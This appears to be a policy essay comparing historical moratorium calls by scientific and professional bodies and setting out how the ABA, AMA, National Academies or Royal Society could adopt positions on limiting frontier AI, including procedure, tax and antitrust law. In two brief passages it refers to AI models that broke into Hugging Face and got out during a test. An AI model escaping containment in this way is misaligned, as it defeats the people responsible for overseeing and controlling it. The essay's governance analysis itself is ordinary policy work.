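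Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a one-page letter in the journal Science, asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

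The 11 signatories asked only for caution with a third type of experiment, which put animal DNA into bacteria. They wrote as a committee, with the endorsement of the Assembly of Life Sciences, a division of the academy's research council. They did not need a vote of the academy's members, and they had no power to enforce their requests.

The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. To that end, the letter's signatories asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

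The signers, including Cohen and Boyer, were giving up work of their own, and a few months' delay can make a scientist miss a discovery. But nobody had a product to protect. The summary of the international meeting, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), notes that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech a year after the meeting, and the same request would probably have been harder to make by then.

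Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed it. That is a strong claim, since nobody was inspecting laboratories, but no well-known breach has come to light. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most agreed that research should resume under strict rules. The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

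Congress considered legal controls but passed none. The NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. Within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the guidelines allowed for changes as scientists learned more. The episode shows that scientists can stop, assess a risk and start again, but not that they prevented a disaster.

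### Executions, 1997

By 1997 the ABA had spent nearly twenty years adopting policies on how courts should handle death penalty cases, and governments had mostly ignored these policies. In 1996 Congress made it harder for federal courts to review death sentences and ended funding for organisations that defended prisoners on death row. Three ABA sections, one of its commissions and three bar associations from Massachusetts and New York responded with a resolution.

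The American Bar Association (1997) called on every jurisdiction with the death penalty to halt executions until it had implemented the association's existing policies. Those policies required competent defence lawyers, independent court review of constitutional claims, efforts to eliminate racial discrimination in sentencing, and no execution of people who had intellectual disabilities or had committed their crimes before age 18. The association said it took no position on the death penalty apart from its policies on those two groups.

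The supporting report drew on problems that lawyers know well, which delegates could object to without having a view on capital punishment. In one capital case, the defence lawyer asked for extra time before sentencing so that he could read the state's death penalty law for the first time. In another, the court let a third-year law student handle most of the trial.

The house of delegates adopted the resolution by 280 votes to 119. The ABA's president and the Clinton administration opposed it, according to the Associated Press' *ABA* (1997), while 20 of the 24 past presidents endorsed it. The president, N. Lee Cooper, told delegates that they were really voting on the death penalty and that supporters should "bring it in the front door" (Prison Legal News' *ABA Calls for Halt to Executions*). He was partly right, because few states were likely to meet the resolution's conditions soon, but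 a delegate who favoured executions after fair trials could still consistently vote for it.

Most members had little to lose from a halt. Few lawyers work on capital cases, and better-funded defence would have meant more paid work for some who did. The larger risk was to the ABA's influence, since politicians at the time were anxious not to look lenient on crime. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABA Vote May Be First Volley in Battle To Check Executions* pointed out an immediate benefit, that the ABA could now lobby on the issue.

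No government had to comply with the American Bar Association (ABA) resolution, and executions rose from 74 in 1997 to 98 in 1999. The Pennsylvania Bar Association passed a similar resolution within nine months. Illinois's governor halted executions in January 2000, but he was responding to a series of wrongful convictions in his state, so the ABA deserves a small share of the credit at most. The ABA's *Gathering Momentum* (2000) recorded changes in law and public policy after the vote, though the association had an obvious interest in finding some. In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and in 2005 it barred the execution of people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. These rulings met one of the resolution's four conditions nationwide, but it is hard to say how far the resolution contributed to them.

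The ABA stayed neutral on capital punishment itself. Rawles (2018) reported that delegates in 2018 overwhelmingly passed another death penalty resolution but defeated an amendment that would have ended this neutrality. One speaker said that he sympathized with the amendment but that the councils that mattered would ignore the ABA if they saw it as an opponent of the death penalty.

### Facial recognition, 2020

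The ACM has also called for a suspension, though few people seem to mention it in the debate about AI. On 30 June 2020, its US Technology Policy Committee published a *Statement on Principles and Prerequisites for the Development, Evaluation and Use* of facial recognition. Its seven main contributors included the committee's chair, James Hendler. The committee speaks in its own name, so it did not have to persuade the ACM's members.

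The committee had concluded that facial recognition too often produced results biased by ethnicity, race or gender, and that people could lose their jobs or their liberty because of these errors. It urged companies and governments to suspend their use of the technology immediately wherever they knew, or could reasonably foresee, that it would harm people's established rights. The suspension would last until legislators passed comprehensive law governing the technology.

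That scope is hard to determine because the committee did not list the uses it wanted to stop. A police force could claim that its use harmed nobody's rights. The statement did not try to stop research. ACM (2020) reported that Hendler expected the technology to have "a bright future" and wanted "a pause until we can get this technology under proper controls".

Most ACM members had almost nothing to lose from the committee's call for a halt. Members who worked for facial recognition companies had more to lose, but the largest companies had already pulled back. Earlier that month, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM had left the general facial recognition business, Amazon had suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft had said it would not sell to US police until there was a federal law. The committee went further than Amazon or Microsoft by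 including private uses, but it did not face united opposition from the industry.

Congress does not appear to have passed the comprehensive law that would end the suspension, and police and companies have kept using the technology. Some cities restricted it, though San Francisco did so a year before the ACM statement. There is little sign that the committee changed what anyone did. Its statement is more useful as a precedent, because it shows an ACM committee can call for a halt on the grounds that companies and governments adopted a technology before anyone had written adequate rules for it. Three years later, the IEEE Standards Association made a similar complaint about generative AI but did not ask for a halt.

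### Heritable genome editing, 2025

Heritable genome editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child could pass the changes on to later generations, whereas the changes made by most gene therapy end with the patient. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison for the work.

In 2015 Edward Lanphier, chairman of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four other researchers argued that nobody should edit human eggs, sperm or embryos. According to Akst's *Call for Germline Editing Moratorium*, Lanphier said their views reflected those of the whole alliance. After He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, *Clinical Germline Gene Editing*, a letter published by the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy (ASGCT), supported steps towards a binding global moratorium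 on clinical testing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* was corrected after ASGCT's executive director explained that prominent members had led the effort.

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (ARM), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy (ASGCT) and the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) jointly called for a 10-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, in ARM's announcement *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). ASGCT and ISCT are professional societies, and ISCT has more than 4,000 members. ARM is closer to a trade association, with more than 400 member organisations, including biotechnology companies. The three had met in Washington that March with scientists, patients, bioethicists, religious leaders and executives. The resulting text appeared in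 ISCT's journal, and leaders of all three bodies and the chief executives of two biotechnology companies helped write it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*. None of the announcements mentions a vote of members.

They wanted a ten-year global moratorium and had given enforcement more thought than the ABA or the ACM committee. They proposed stronger treaties and national laws, a ban on patents, loss of funding for researchers who broke the moratorium, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials. But STAT noted that the statement had no legal force.

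The moratorium required almost no change from the members. The United States and most of Europe already banned heritable editing, and about 70 countries have laws against it. Many members develop gene therapies for existing patients, and ASGCT's chief executive cited those therapies as a reason not to pursue heritable editing. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (November 2025), the three organisations warned that companies working on it could undermine public trust in the whole field of genetic medicine. The moratorium would therefore help protect the members' own businesses from a scandal. There were also real safety concerns, because an edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells or alter the wrong genes, and later generations would inherit the mistakes.

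The condition for lifting the moratorium soon became less clear. Ten years is easy to measure, but the November statement said that heritable editing must stay off limits until there were strong governance, a compelling medical need and safety data across several generations. By August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, wanted the moratorium to last until society reached a consensus, which nobody has the authority to declare. Kerry Bowman, a Canadian bioethicist, supported the aim but doubted that anyone would use the ten years well. He told Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* that without a coordinated plan, the subject might just be set aside.

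The moratorium did not deter some companies. Two startups that planned to edit embryos have closed, but they blamed money and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of one of them, soon started another, Origin Genomics. In September 2026 it was testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos and hoped to persuade Congress to lift the US ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The law appears to restrain these companies far more than the moratorium does.

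The science is also improving. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, describes two studies in which a more precise technique reduced the risk of damaged chromosomes in embryos. Both teams still found unintended edits, as well as embryos in which only some cells had the change. If researchers solve those problems, the societies will have to rely more on their ethical arguments, and members are likely to disagree more about those.

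### Microbiologists and risky pathogen research

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which has more than 36,000 members, has faced a similar question about gain-of-function experiments since 2012. These experiments give an organism new abilities, and a few make a dangerous virus more harmful or easier to catch. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported that two groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air, and that the outcry led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

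In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. The pause was fairly narrow. The head of a funding agency could exempt urgent work, and the health department, HHS, said the review that followed was meant to be "time-limited".

Writing in mBio, one of ASM's journals, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2014) objected to the pause in *Vagueness and costs of the pause on gain-of-function (GOF) experiments on pathogens*. They complained that the government had started it before any meaningful discussion, and they could not see why it was necessary when officials already gave such experiments extra review. In a comment he co-wrote in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), Imperiale said he had signed statements by both of the rival groups of scientists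 because he saw benefits and safety problems. He wanted discussion but not a moratorium. mBio also accepted an article by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who supported a moratorium, so the journal's articles at that point did not represent ASM's own position.

ASM's position has been clearer since 2023, when its academy held a workshop for scientists with differing views. According to Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, the participants found that research on infectious agents is necessary and that the worrying experiments are a very small fraction of biology. American Society for Microbiology (2023) presented the results as a basis for better oversight.

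When Congress considered banning federal funding for gain-of-function research in December 2024, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) organised a letter against the ban, which several other scientific societies signed. *ASM and Partners Raise Concerns on Research 'Blanket Ban'* argued that a ban would leave American troops exposed to biological attack, and offered help with oversight that would not sacrifice US scientific leadership. AI companies make similar arguments about China. ASM does not appear to have ever called for a halt itself.

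Few of ASM's members do the most dangerous experiments, so a precise ban would not have affected most of them. They probably feared an imprecise one. A microbiologist who alters a harmless virus to make a vaccine may reasonably worry that an official will classify the work as gain of function.

### Why some bodies called for a halt and ASM did not

| Call | Who adopted it | What it would stop | Until when | Cost to most members | What followed |
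|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An academy committee | Two types of experiment | Better evaluation of hazards, or ways to prevent spread | Low for most academy members, real for the signatories | Researchers complied; rules replaced the halt |
| Executions, 1997 | ABA house of delegates, 280 to 119 | All US executions | Governments adopt four fairness policies | Very low | Executions rose at first; one condition later met nationwide |
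| Facial recognition, 2020 | An ACM policy committee | Uses that foreseeably harm rights | A comprehensive law | Very low | Use continued; no such law |
| Heritable genome editing, 2025 | Leaders of two societies and a trade association | Use in human reproduction | At least ten years, with conditions added later | Very low; some benefit | Existing bans remain; startups carry on |
| Pathogen research, from 2012 | No call; ASM opposed a funding ban | A set of experiments that is hard to define | Varied; the 2014 pause was temporary | Uncertain, and possibly high | ASM asked for oversight instead |

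Narrow scope, a clear exit condition and a light burden on members might each help explain why these calls were adopted. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are the well-known ones. A society that voted down a moratorium in committee would probably have left little record. In most of the successful cases, success means only that a text was adopted.

#### Narrow scope

Narrow scope helped in 1974 because biologists could tell at once from the letter whether it covered a planned experiment. But scope matters less than that case suggests. The ABA wanted to stop every execution in the country, and the ACM committee's wording was too loose to apply with confidence. The government's 2014 pause covered only three viruses, yet prominent microbiologists objected to it.

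A limit on frontier AI might apply to only a handful of companies, but a general-purpose model goes into thousands of products, so delaying one training run affects many more people than delaying a plasmid experiment did. Automated AI research would be even harder to define, because much of it looks like ordinary programming. A computing society might well react as ASM did if its members feared that a limit would spread to their own work.

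#### A stated exit condition

All four calls included a condition for ending the halt, which made it easier for people to support one without agreeing on what should ultimately happen. The ABA's resolution is the best example, because opponents of the death penalty could vote with people who only wanted fair trials. A resolution on frontier AI could attract similarly mixed support by taking no position on whether anyone should eventually build superintelligence.

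The conditions for ending the halts did less to make them work. Berg's committee asked for a meeting on a definite timetable and for a public body to write the rules, and the halt ended within about seven months. The ACM committee left it to legislators to end its halt, and they never acted. FLI's proposed prohibition on superintelligence would end only with scientific consensus and public support, which makes it closer to the later versions of the gene-editing moratorium than to Berg's letter.

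A better-drafted condition would solve only part of the problem. Biologists in 1975 could use airlocks and weakened bacteria to contain a risky experiment while they studied the hazard. AI researchers have no containment they trust as much, and the models that broke into Hugging Face got out during a test. A pause to evaluate frontier AI could therefore last much longer than seven months, and members would be right to ask about its length before voting.

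#### Low cost to most members

The explanation that best fits these cases is that most members had little to lose from a halt. Most lawyers do not handle capital cases, most computer scientists do not sell facial recognition, and gene therapy companies were glad to distance themselves from designer babies. ASM's members had more reason to worry, and they opposed the ban. Berg's committee is the partial exception, since its members gave up experiments of their own, but only for a short time and before there was an industry to object.

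By this measure, the AMA and the ABA should find it fairly easy to support limits on frontier AI, and so should the ACM, since most of its members do not train frontier models. But frontier AI is commercial on a far larger scale than recombinant DNA research was in 1974. Some ACM members work for the companies that train these models, and many others use those companies' products or hope to work for them.

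The bodies that gave up the least by calling for a halt also had the least power to bring one about. The ABA could not stop executions, and the ACM committee could not switch off cameras. Berg's letter worked largely because the people who signed it did the experiments themselves, and because the NIH paid for most of the field and could later enforce the rules. In frontier AI, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors are in the signatories' position, but most of the money comes from private investors rather than a public agency.

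## How does a society adopt a position, and where can a proposal fail?

Paul Berg's committee decided at a single meeting in 1974 to ask for a halt to certain DNA experiments. The ABA's call for a halt to executions needed a majority of the 399 delegates who voted. Each body has its own rules on who may introduce a proposal, who may block it and whose name goes on the result. Most use one of the four routes below. Apart from the ABA and AMA filing deadlines, the times given are rough estimates.

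| Route | Who may propose | Who reviews | Who can block | Time | Who the result speaks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee statement (ACM, IEEE-USA) | Committee members | The committee, and sometimes a board | A few committee or board members | Weeks to months | The committee or unit |
| House of delegates (ABA, AMA) | Sections, member associations and some individuals | A rules committee (ABA) or reference committee (AMA) | Organised opponents before the meeting, or a majority on the floor | About 90 days from filing to vote at the ABA and 45 at the AMA, plus drafting | The whole association |
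| Commissioned study (US National Academies) | A sponsor, usually a federal agency | Academy leaders approve the question; outside experts review the report | Anyone whose money or approval the study needs | One to two years | The expert committee, with the academies as publisher |
| Governing council (Royal Society) | Council members, officers and staff | The council, with outside experts for long reports | The council | Days for a letter, a year or more for a report | The academy |

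Committees can act quickly, but they speak for few people. A council can act just as quickly and speak for the whole academy, which helps explain how the British academies responded so promptly to the Bletchley summit.

### Committee statements

A campaigner has to persuade the fewest people by this route. The ACM's statement on facial recognition had seven main contributors, and the society's 100,000 members did not vote on it.

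IEEE-USA describes its AI policy committee as a group of members with relevant expertise that meets as needed. Staff use the committee's position statements when they lobby Congress, comment on proposed rules or approach federal officials. The 2023 statement on AI governance also went to IEEE-USA's board, so a proposal can fail there even if the committee supports it.

IEEE-USA says that the committee's statements reflect a "consensus viewpoint" of the IEEE's US members. This description is generous, because IEEE-USA mentions no poll of those members. A legislator should treat such a statement as the judgement of informed volunteers, which is still useful.

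Volunteers sometimes serve in more than one society. Jeanna Matthews, who co-wrote the ACM's 2023 principles on generative AI, is listed by IEEE-USA as a co-chair of its AI committee. The list may be out of date, but it suggests that a few people could advance or block a proposal in both societies. The committee also recommends some sceptical reading, including a 2017 article on why people should not worry about "supersmart AI" taking all the jobs. The committee's members may think differently now.

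A proposal usually fails in committee, before any public vote that could be reported. The chair doesn't put it on the agenda, or the members cannot agree on a draft.

#### Who may speak for the IEEE

Under the IEEE's rules, generally only the board of directors, or somebody acting on its authority, can take a position for the whole organisation. Other units may speak on subjects within their competence if they make clear that they speak for themselves. The Standards Association's 2023 communique on generative AI therefore carried a disclaimer, even though the IEEE's president-elect had helped to write it.

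The limit on subjects also means that an engineering body could more easily justify a statement on whether tests can detect dangerous capabilities than one on whether the United States should negotiate with China about training runs. IEEE-USA could make a request to Congress, but a request to governments around the world would normally have to come from the IEEE itself, whose board answers to members in many countries, including China.

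### A resolution on automated AI research at the ABA

The ABA's house of delegates has more than 550 members from the association's own groups and from state, local and specialty bars, according to ABA Journal's *ABA House calls out law firm intimidation, supports the First Amendment*. Some bars hold several seats. The California Lawyers Association has 11, according to its *CLA Delegate and Alternate Delegate Positions to the ABA House of Delegates* (2025).

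Suppose that some members want the house to adopt this invented text:

"The American Bar Association urges Congress to fund methods of verifying how developers use AI systems to build better ones, and to authorise a federal agency, subject to judicial review, to slow or suspend that work when a developer does not meet defined safety conditions."

This is level 4 on the position scale because the ABA would be asking Congress to create a power, not asking anyone to use it yet. The reference to judicial review gives delegates a legal question they can judge without knowing much about AI.

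#### Finding a sponsor

The ABA's *Daily Journal* (2026) shows that sections, standing committees, state and territorial bar associations, and two members acting on their own sponsored resolutions in February 2026. An individual member could therefore propose the AI text, but a section would give it more weight. The Section of Science & Technology Law is an obvious choice, since it co-sponsored Resolution 604 on human control. A section normally acts through its council, so the council would vote first, and the proposal could easily fail there.

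Since 2021, the sponsor has also had to show that a resolution advances at least one of the American Bar Association's four goals, which are to serve members, improve the profession, eliminate bias and enhance diversity, and advance the rule of law (Johnston, 2022, *2022 Annual Meeting of the ABA House of Delegates*). The House of Delegates made this rule in response to criticism of earlier resolutions, according to Law360's *Future ABA Resolutions Must Stick To New Limits*.

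The rule does not seem very strict in practice. In August 2022, for example, the house backed self-determination for Western Sahara and Medicare coverage of compression items for people with lymphedema. A resolution on the legal powers of a federal agency should also qualify because it concerns the rule of law, especially if it deals with notice, evidence and appeals. An argument about the probability of human extinction would fit the goals less well.

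#### Filing on time

The ABA's *Important Dates* (2024) gives the full timetable for a summer meeting. The last column gives estimated dates for 2027, based on the same intervals and assuming that the house's summer session begins on the first Monday in August, as it did in 2024 and 2026. If the session begins on the second Monday, as it did in 2022, each date would be a week later. A sponsor would need to confirm the dates with the ABA.

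| Stage | 2024 | Estimate for a session starting 2 August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| File the resolution and its report | 7 May | 4 May |
| Committee on Rules and Calendar meets | 17–19 May | 14–16 May |
| Last updates and corrections | 28 May | 25 May |
| Final list of co-sponsors | 10 June | 7 June |
| House meets | 5–6 August | 2–3 August |

The sponsor should therefore start in the winter. A section council needs time to read a draft, other groups need time to consider co-sponsoring it, and the accompanying report has to explain automated AI research to lawyers who may never have heard of it.

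The house will meet sooner than that, at the midyear conference in Chicago, probably on the last day, 1 February 2027. But the deadline for the midyear meeting of 17 February 2020 was 89 days earlier, on 20 November 2019 (ABA, 2019). A similar interval would have put the Chicago deadline in early November 2026, weeks before Anthropic announced its delay.

The house can adopt a resolution that is filed late. After the 2020 presidential election it adopted two late-filed policies on election law, according to the blog Mile High Gay Guy. Both concerned an urgent dispute in a field that lawyers know well. A sponsor could argue that the events of 2026 also justify an exception, but delegates given a novel AI proposal at short notice could fairly object.

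#### The rules committee and the known opponents

The Committee on Rules and Calendar examines sponsors' filings and prepares the agenda. Since February 2026, the house's rules have required sponsors to check the citations in their resolutions and reports and to have a lawful basis for using them. The house probably had AI-invented citations in mind, which would be especially embarrassing in a resolution about the dangers of AI.

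The same amendment requires a sponsor to consult any known opponents before resubmitting a resolution that the committee has already received. The opponents don't have to agree, at least according to the ABA's summary. But a sponsor who files a weak draft to start a conversation can't quietly try again six months later, because the opponents will hear about the second attempt before the delegates do.

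Resolution 702, adopted the same day, shows how this kind of consultation can work. It supported free and civil debate among ABA members and the participation of lawyers with a wide range of views. Its sponsors, Thomas Lyons and William Johnston, belonged to the Crossroads Caucus, an informal group that presents alternative views within the ABA. They give their account in *A meeting at the crossroads* (ABA Journal, 2026).

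The caucus withdrew its first version before it reached the agenda, because others opposed it. It prepared another in November 2025, which the ABA's diversity centre and civil rights section also opposed. The association's president asked two past presidents to mediate. From December the two sides exchanged drafts, held video meetings and finally met in person for three hours. They sent the house an agreed text on the evening of 6 February, three days before the vote, and delegates amended it twice more on the floor.

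The sponsors present this as a success. It also shows how much work a fairly mild resolution can require, even when an experienced delegate like Johnston sponsors it. Under the new rule, an AI resolution that failed once would have to go through at least some of this process.

The proposal's most likely opponents are intellectual property lawyers, who may worry about inspectors seeing trade secrets; antitrust lawyers, who may dislike any scheme that brings AI companies together to coordinate; and delegates who have AI companies as clients. The sponsor would do well to approach all of them before filing, because changes are much easier to make in April than in July.

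#### On the floor

Items that are expected to face no opposition go on a consent calendar, which the house approves in one vote. Delegates can remove an item for separate debate. According to the ABA (2024), the deadline for removal in 2024 was two days before the meeting, and nobody removed anything. The association's Board of Governors recommended two of that year's resolutions. The AI resolution would probably need a debate, and a recommendation from the board would help.

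If a resolution has no opposition, the chair may give the mover five minutes and every other speaker two. Debate on an opposed resolution can run longer. Delegates first vote by voice, and if the chair is unsure of the result, tellers count the people standing. A voice vote doesn't record how anyone voted. This protects delegates with clients in the AI industry, but campaigners may have no margin to quote.

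Most resolutions that reach this stage succeed. Of the 32 items on the agenda in February 2026, the house approved 31, and the sponsor withdrew the other, which asked the US government to support negotiations on a treaty against crimes against humanity. Sponsors usually drop or rewrite the most contentious proposals before this stage, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that the ABA agrees to almost anything.

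The house sometimes votes proposals down. Johnston recalls a 2022 resolution that lost by a single vote. ABA Journal reported that the house also rejected model rules on collaborative law after much debate, even though the national body that drafts uniform state laws had proposed them.

Delegates who disliked the AI resolution would have several options short of defeating it:

- **Amend it.** They could replace the power to "slow or suspend" automated AI research with a power to "study" it. The ABA would then have a policy on the subject, but at level 2.
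- **Refer it.** They could send it back to the sponsor or to another group for more work. Because the house meets only twice a year, this would cost at least six months.
- **Persuade the sponsor to withdraw it.** A sponsor may prefer this to a public defeat that AI companies could quote for years.

Amendment is the most dangerous of these for a campaigner, because a resolution that passes without its essential words could still look like a victory. Before the meeting, the sponsor should decide which words are essential and be ready to withdraw the resolution if the members remove them.

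#### After adoption

Once the house adopts a resolution, the ABA's officers, staff and volunteer leaders may promote it to legislators and courts, Johnston explains. They do not have to make it a priority. Only the resolution becomes policy, so an account of the break-in at Hugging Face in the supporting report would not become the ABA's official view of what happened. The house also archives old policies from time to time, and a resolution written around the AI systems of 2027 could soon look old.

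An ABA section that does not want to wait for the House of Delegates can, under certain conditions, get permission to comment on a bill in its own name. It must state that it is not speaking for the association. This could be useful if, before the House of Delegates next met, Congress took up a bill like the one Amodei proposed, though a legislator would give the comments less weight than a position of the whole association.

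Members filed further proposed amendments to the constitution, bylaws and house rules for the August 2026 meeting, according to ABA Journal's *ABA Notices* (2026), so sponsors should recheck the rules before filing.

### How the AMA differs

The AMA gives members more chance to speak before its House of Delegates votes. Each resolution goes to a reference committee, a small panel of delegates that hears testimony online and in person, deliberates in private and recommends what the house should do. A doctor with a strong case about AI could therefore address the committee without being a delegate. But the committee can recommend a milder text. The house can accept many recommendations at once through a consent calendar, and although delegates can pull out any item they want to debate, busy delegates may accept the milder text without much discussion.

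The AMA considers resolutions at two meetings a year. It says the autumn meeting takes only those that concern advocacy or ethics or are too urgent to wait. A request to Congress about frontier AI would presumably count as advocacy. The on-time deadline for the November 2026 meeting is 22 September, 45 days ahead. A similar interval would put the deadline for the annual meeting, usually held in June, in late April.

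Referral can be slow and still end in defeat. At its 2025 annual meeting, the house sent a report on its own bylaws back to the council that wrote it. Witnesses had supported most of the changes, but the house rejected the proposal that November, according to the AMA's *Reports of the Council on Constitution and Bylaws* (2025). Since even a proposal about internal rules can fail this way, the sponsor of an AI resolution should not assume that broad agreement on most of it will be enough to pass its most important part.

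When the AMA adopts a report, it adopts the recommendations and files the rest, as its *Status Implementation of Resolutions and Report Recommendations* (2025) shows. A sponsor who wants the AMA to recognise catastrophic risk must therefore put that recognition in a recommendation, not in the report's background section.

### A study by the US National Academies

Before the National Academies can endorse a limit, a sponsor has to pay for a study and agree with the academies on a written statement of the question, called a statement of task. The academies then appoint a committee, check its members for conflicts of interest and let the public comment on the proposed names. The committee hears evidence in public but deliberates in private. Outside experts review its draft, and the sponsor cannot rewrite the findings.

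The sponsor's influence therefore comes mostly at the beginning. If an agency asks only about the benefits of automated research, the committee will have little room to discuss limits, much as the life sciences committee had little room to discuss general-purpose models.

The wording of the question also affects whether the academies can accept it. "Should governments slow frontier AI?" is likely to get a political answer, and many experts would decline to serve on a committee that had to give one. A better question would be "What evidence would show that developers can control systems that do automated AI research, and how could governments verify it?" A committee could answer that from research. If it found no such evidence, it could recommend that the government acquire the power to slow the work.

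The life sciences study was published about a year and a half after the executive order that requested it. Congress can also require a study by law, but then supporters have to get the law passed, and an agency has to find the money before the committee starts. AI systems could improve a great deal in that time. A workshop or a small expert consultation is faster, though the resulting publications usually contain no formal recommendations.

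A committee may also fail to agree. Its members can write a dissent, but academy committees try hard to avoid one, and the easiest way is to recommend something everybody can accept. Because AI researchers are sharply divided over limits on advanced AI, that recommendation could well be for more research.

### A decision by a governing council

The Royal Society's fellows elect a council of about two dozen, which governs the academy and can approve a statement in its name. The fellows do not vote on the text. For a long report, the Society usually appoints a working group first. Its 2009 report on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, went from a working group to an independent panel of reviewers and then to the council.

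A campaigner with good contacts among the officers could get a short statement through this process quickly. The officers could stop it just as quickly by deciding the subject was too political or that somebody else should deal with it. Fellows who disagree have ways to press the council, but they cannot normally put a text to a vote as an ABA section can.

Joint statements are harder to adopt because the leaders of several academies have to accept the same wording. This may be why the G7 academies' 2024 statement demanded "formal safety guarantees" without defining them. The academies could probably agree on the phrase more easily than on a test that a particular model would fail.

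If the NAS leads the drafting of the G7 statements in 2027, its officers will have considerable influence over the choice of subjects. The 2026 statements came out in May, so the academies may well choose next year's subjects during the winter. A fellow or member who wants the academies to return to AI should write to the officers now, before drafting begins.

### What US law allows

Tax law rarely prevents a society from adopting a position on AI, though society officers sometimes turn down political requests by saying that the law forbids them. Antitrust law matters more, but mainly when a society tries to control what its members do.

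#### Tax law and lobbying

The ACM, the IEEE and the NAS are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. They may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of their activities. That phrase is vague, so Congress gave most charities the option of a spending test. Under this test, a charity's annual lobbying limit is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, plus smaller percentages of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. At most a quarter of that limit can go toward urging the general public to contact legislators.

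The law defines lobbying fairly narrowly, as attempts to influence specific legislation, which can include a proposal not yet introduced. It does not cover comments to an agency on a proposed regulation, or balanced research that lets readers reach their own conclusions. A treaty that needs the Senate's approval counts as legislation once US officials begin to negotiate it. A charity could therefore publish a serious study of how to verify an AI agreement without using its lobbying allowance, but a campaign for senators to approve the agreement would use some of it.

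For a society the size of the ACM, adopting a statement and sending it to Congress would use very little of any plausible limit on lobbying spending. A long advertising campaign would use much more. The only absolute rule is that a charity may not support or oppose a candidate for office. The ACM could call for a pause in AI development, but it could not endorse Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate who has called for one.

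The ABA and the AMA are professional associations under section 501(c)(6), which sets no general cap on lobbying that serves their members' common interests. Members usually cannot deduct the part of their dues that pays for lobbying, and the association must tell them how much that is or pay a tax itself. The ABA also has a charitable arm, the Fund for Justice and Education, which must follow the stricter lobbying rules for charities. None of these rules would stop either association's house of delegates from adopting a resolution on frontier AI.

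#### Petitioning for a limit

The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It matters to professional societies because their members often compete with one another. But it does not stop a society from asking the government to pass a law, even one that would restrain competition.

The rule is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a genuine attempt to influence legislation, whatever the railroads' motives. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials. The protection does not cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a competitor.

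The hypothetical ABA resolution is plainly on the safe side of this line. A request that Congress suspend training runs above some level of capability, or let AI companies agree on a slower pace without breaking antitrust law, would be too. If Congress then passed the law, Congress would be restraining trade, not the society.

#### Organising members to refuse work

A society has much less protection if it tries to impose the limit itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good and does not let a profession decide otherwise. The Court also upheld an order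 barring the society from issuing policy statements that called competitive bidding unethical.

If the ACM forbade members to work on automated AI research and expelled anyone who did, it would probably say that it was protecting the public, and it might be right. But the engineers made the same argument, and a court could well see the rule as an agreement to deny skilled labour to a few companies.

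A boycott can break antitrust law even when it is meant to influence a government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C. refused to take new cases defending poor people until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the lawyers could ask the city for more money, but that they broke antitrust law by agreeing to withhold their services until they got it.

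AI researchers would have some better arguments. They would not be asking for higher pay, and the courts have protected some boycotts with purely political aims. Most are also employees, not competing businesses, and labour law protects some joint refusals to work. Professional ethics can also restrict work, as when the AMA tells doctors not to take part in executions, a position it has long held. But that rule has little effect on commercial competition, while a refusal to train frontier models would affect a very large market. A society's lawyers would probably advise against testing these arguments in court.

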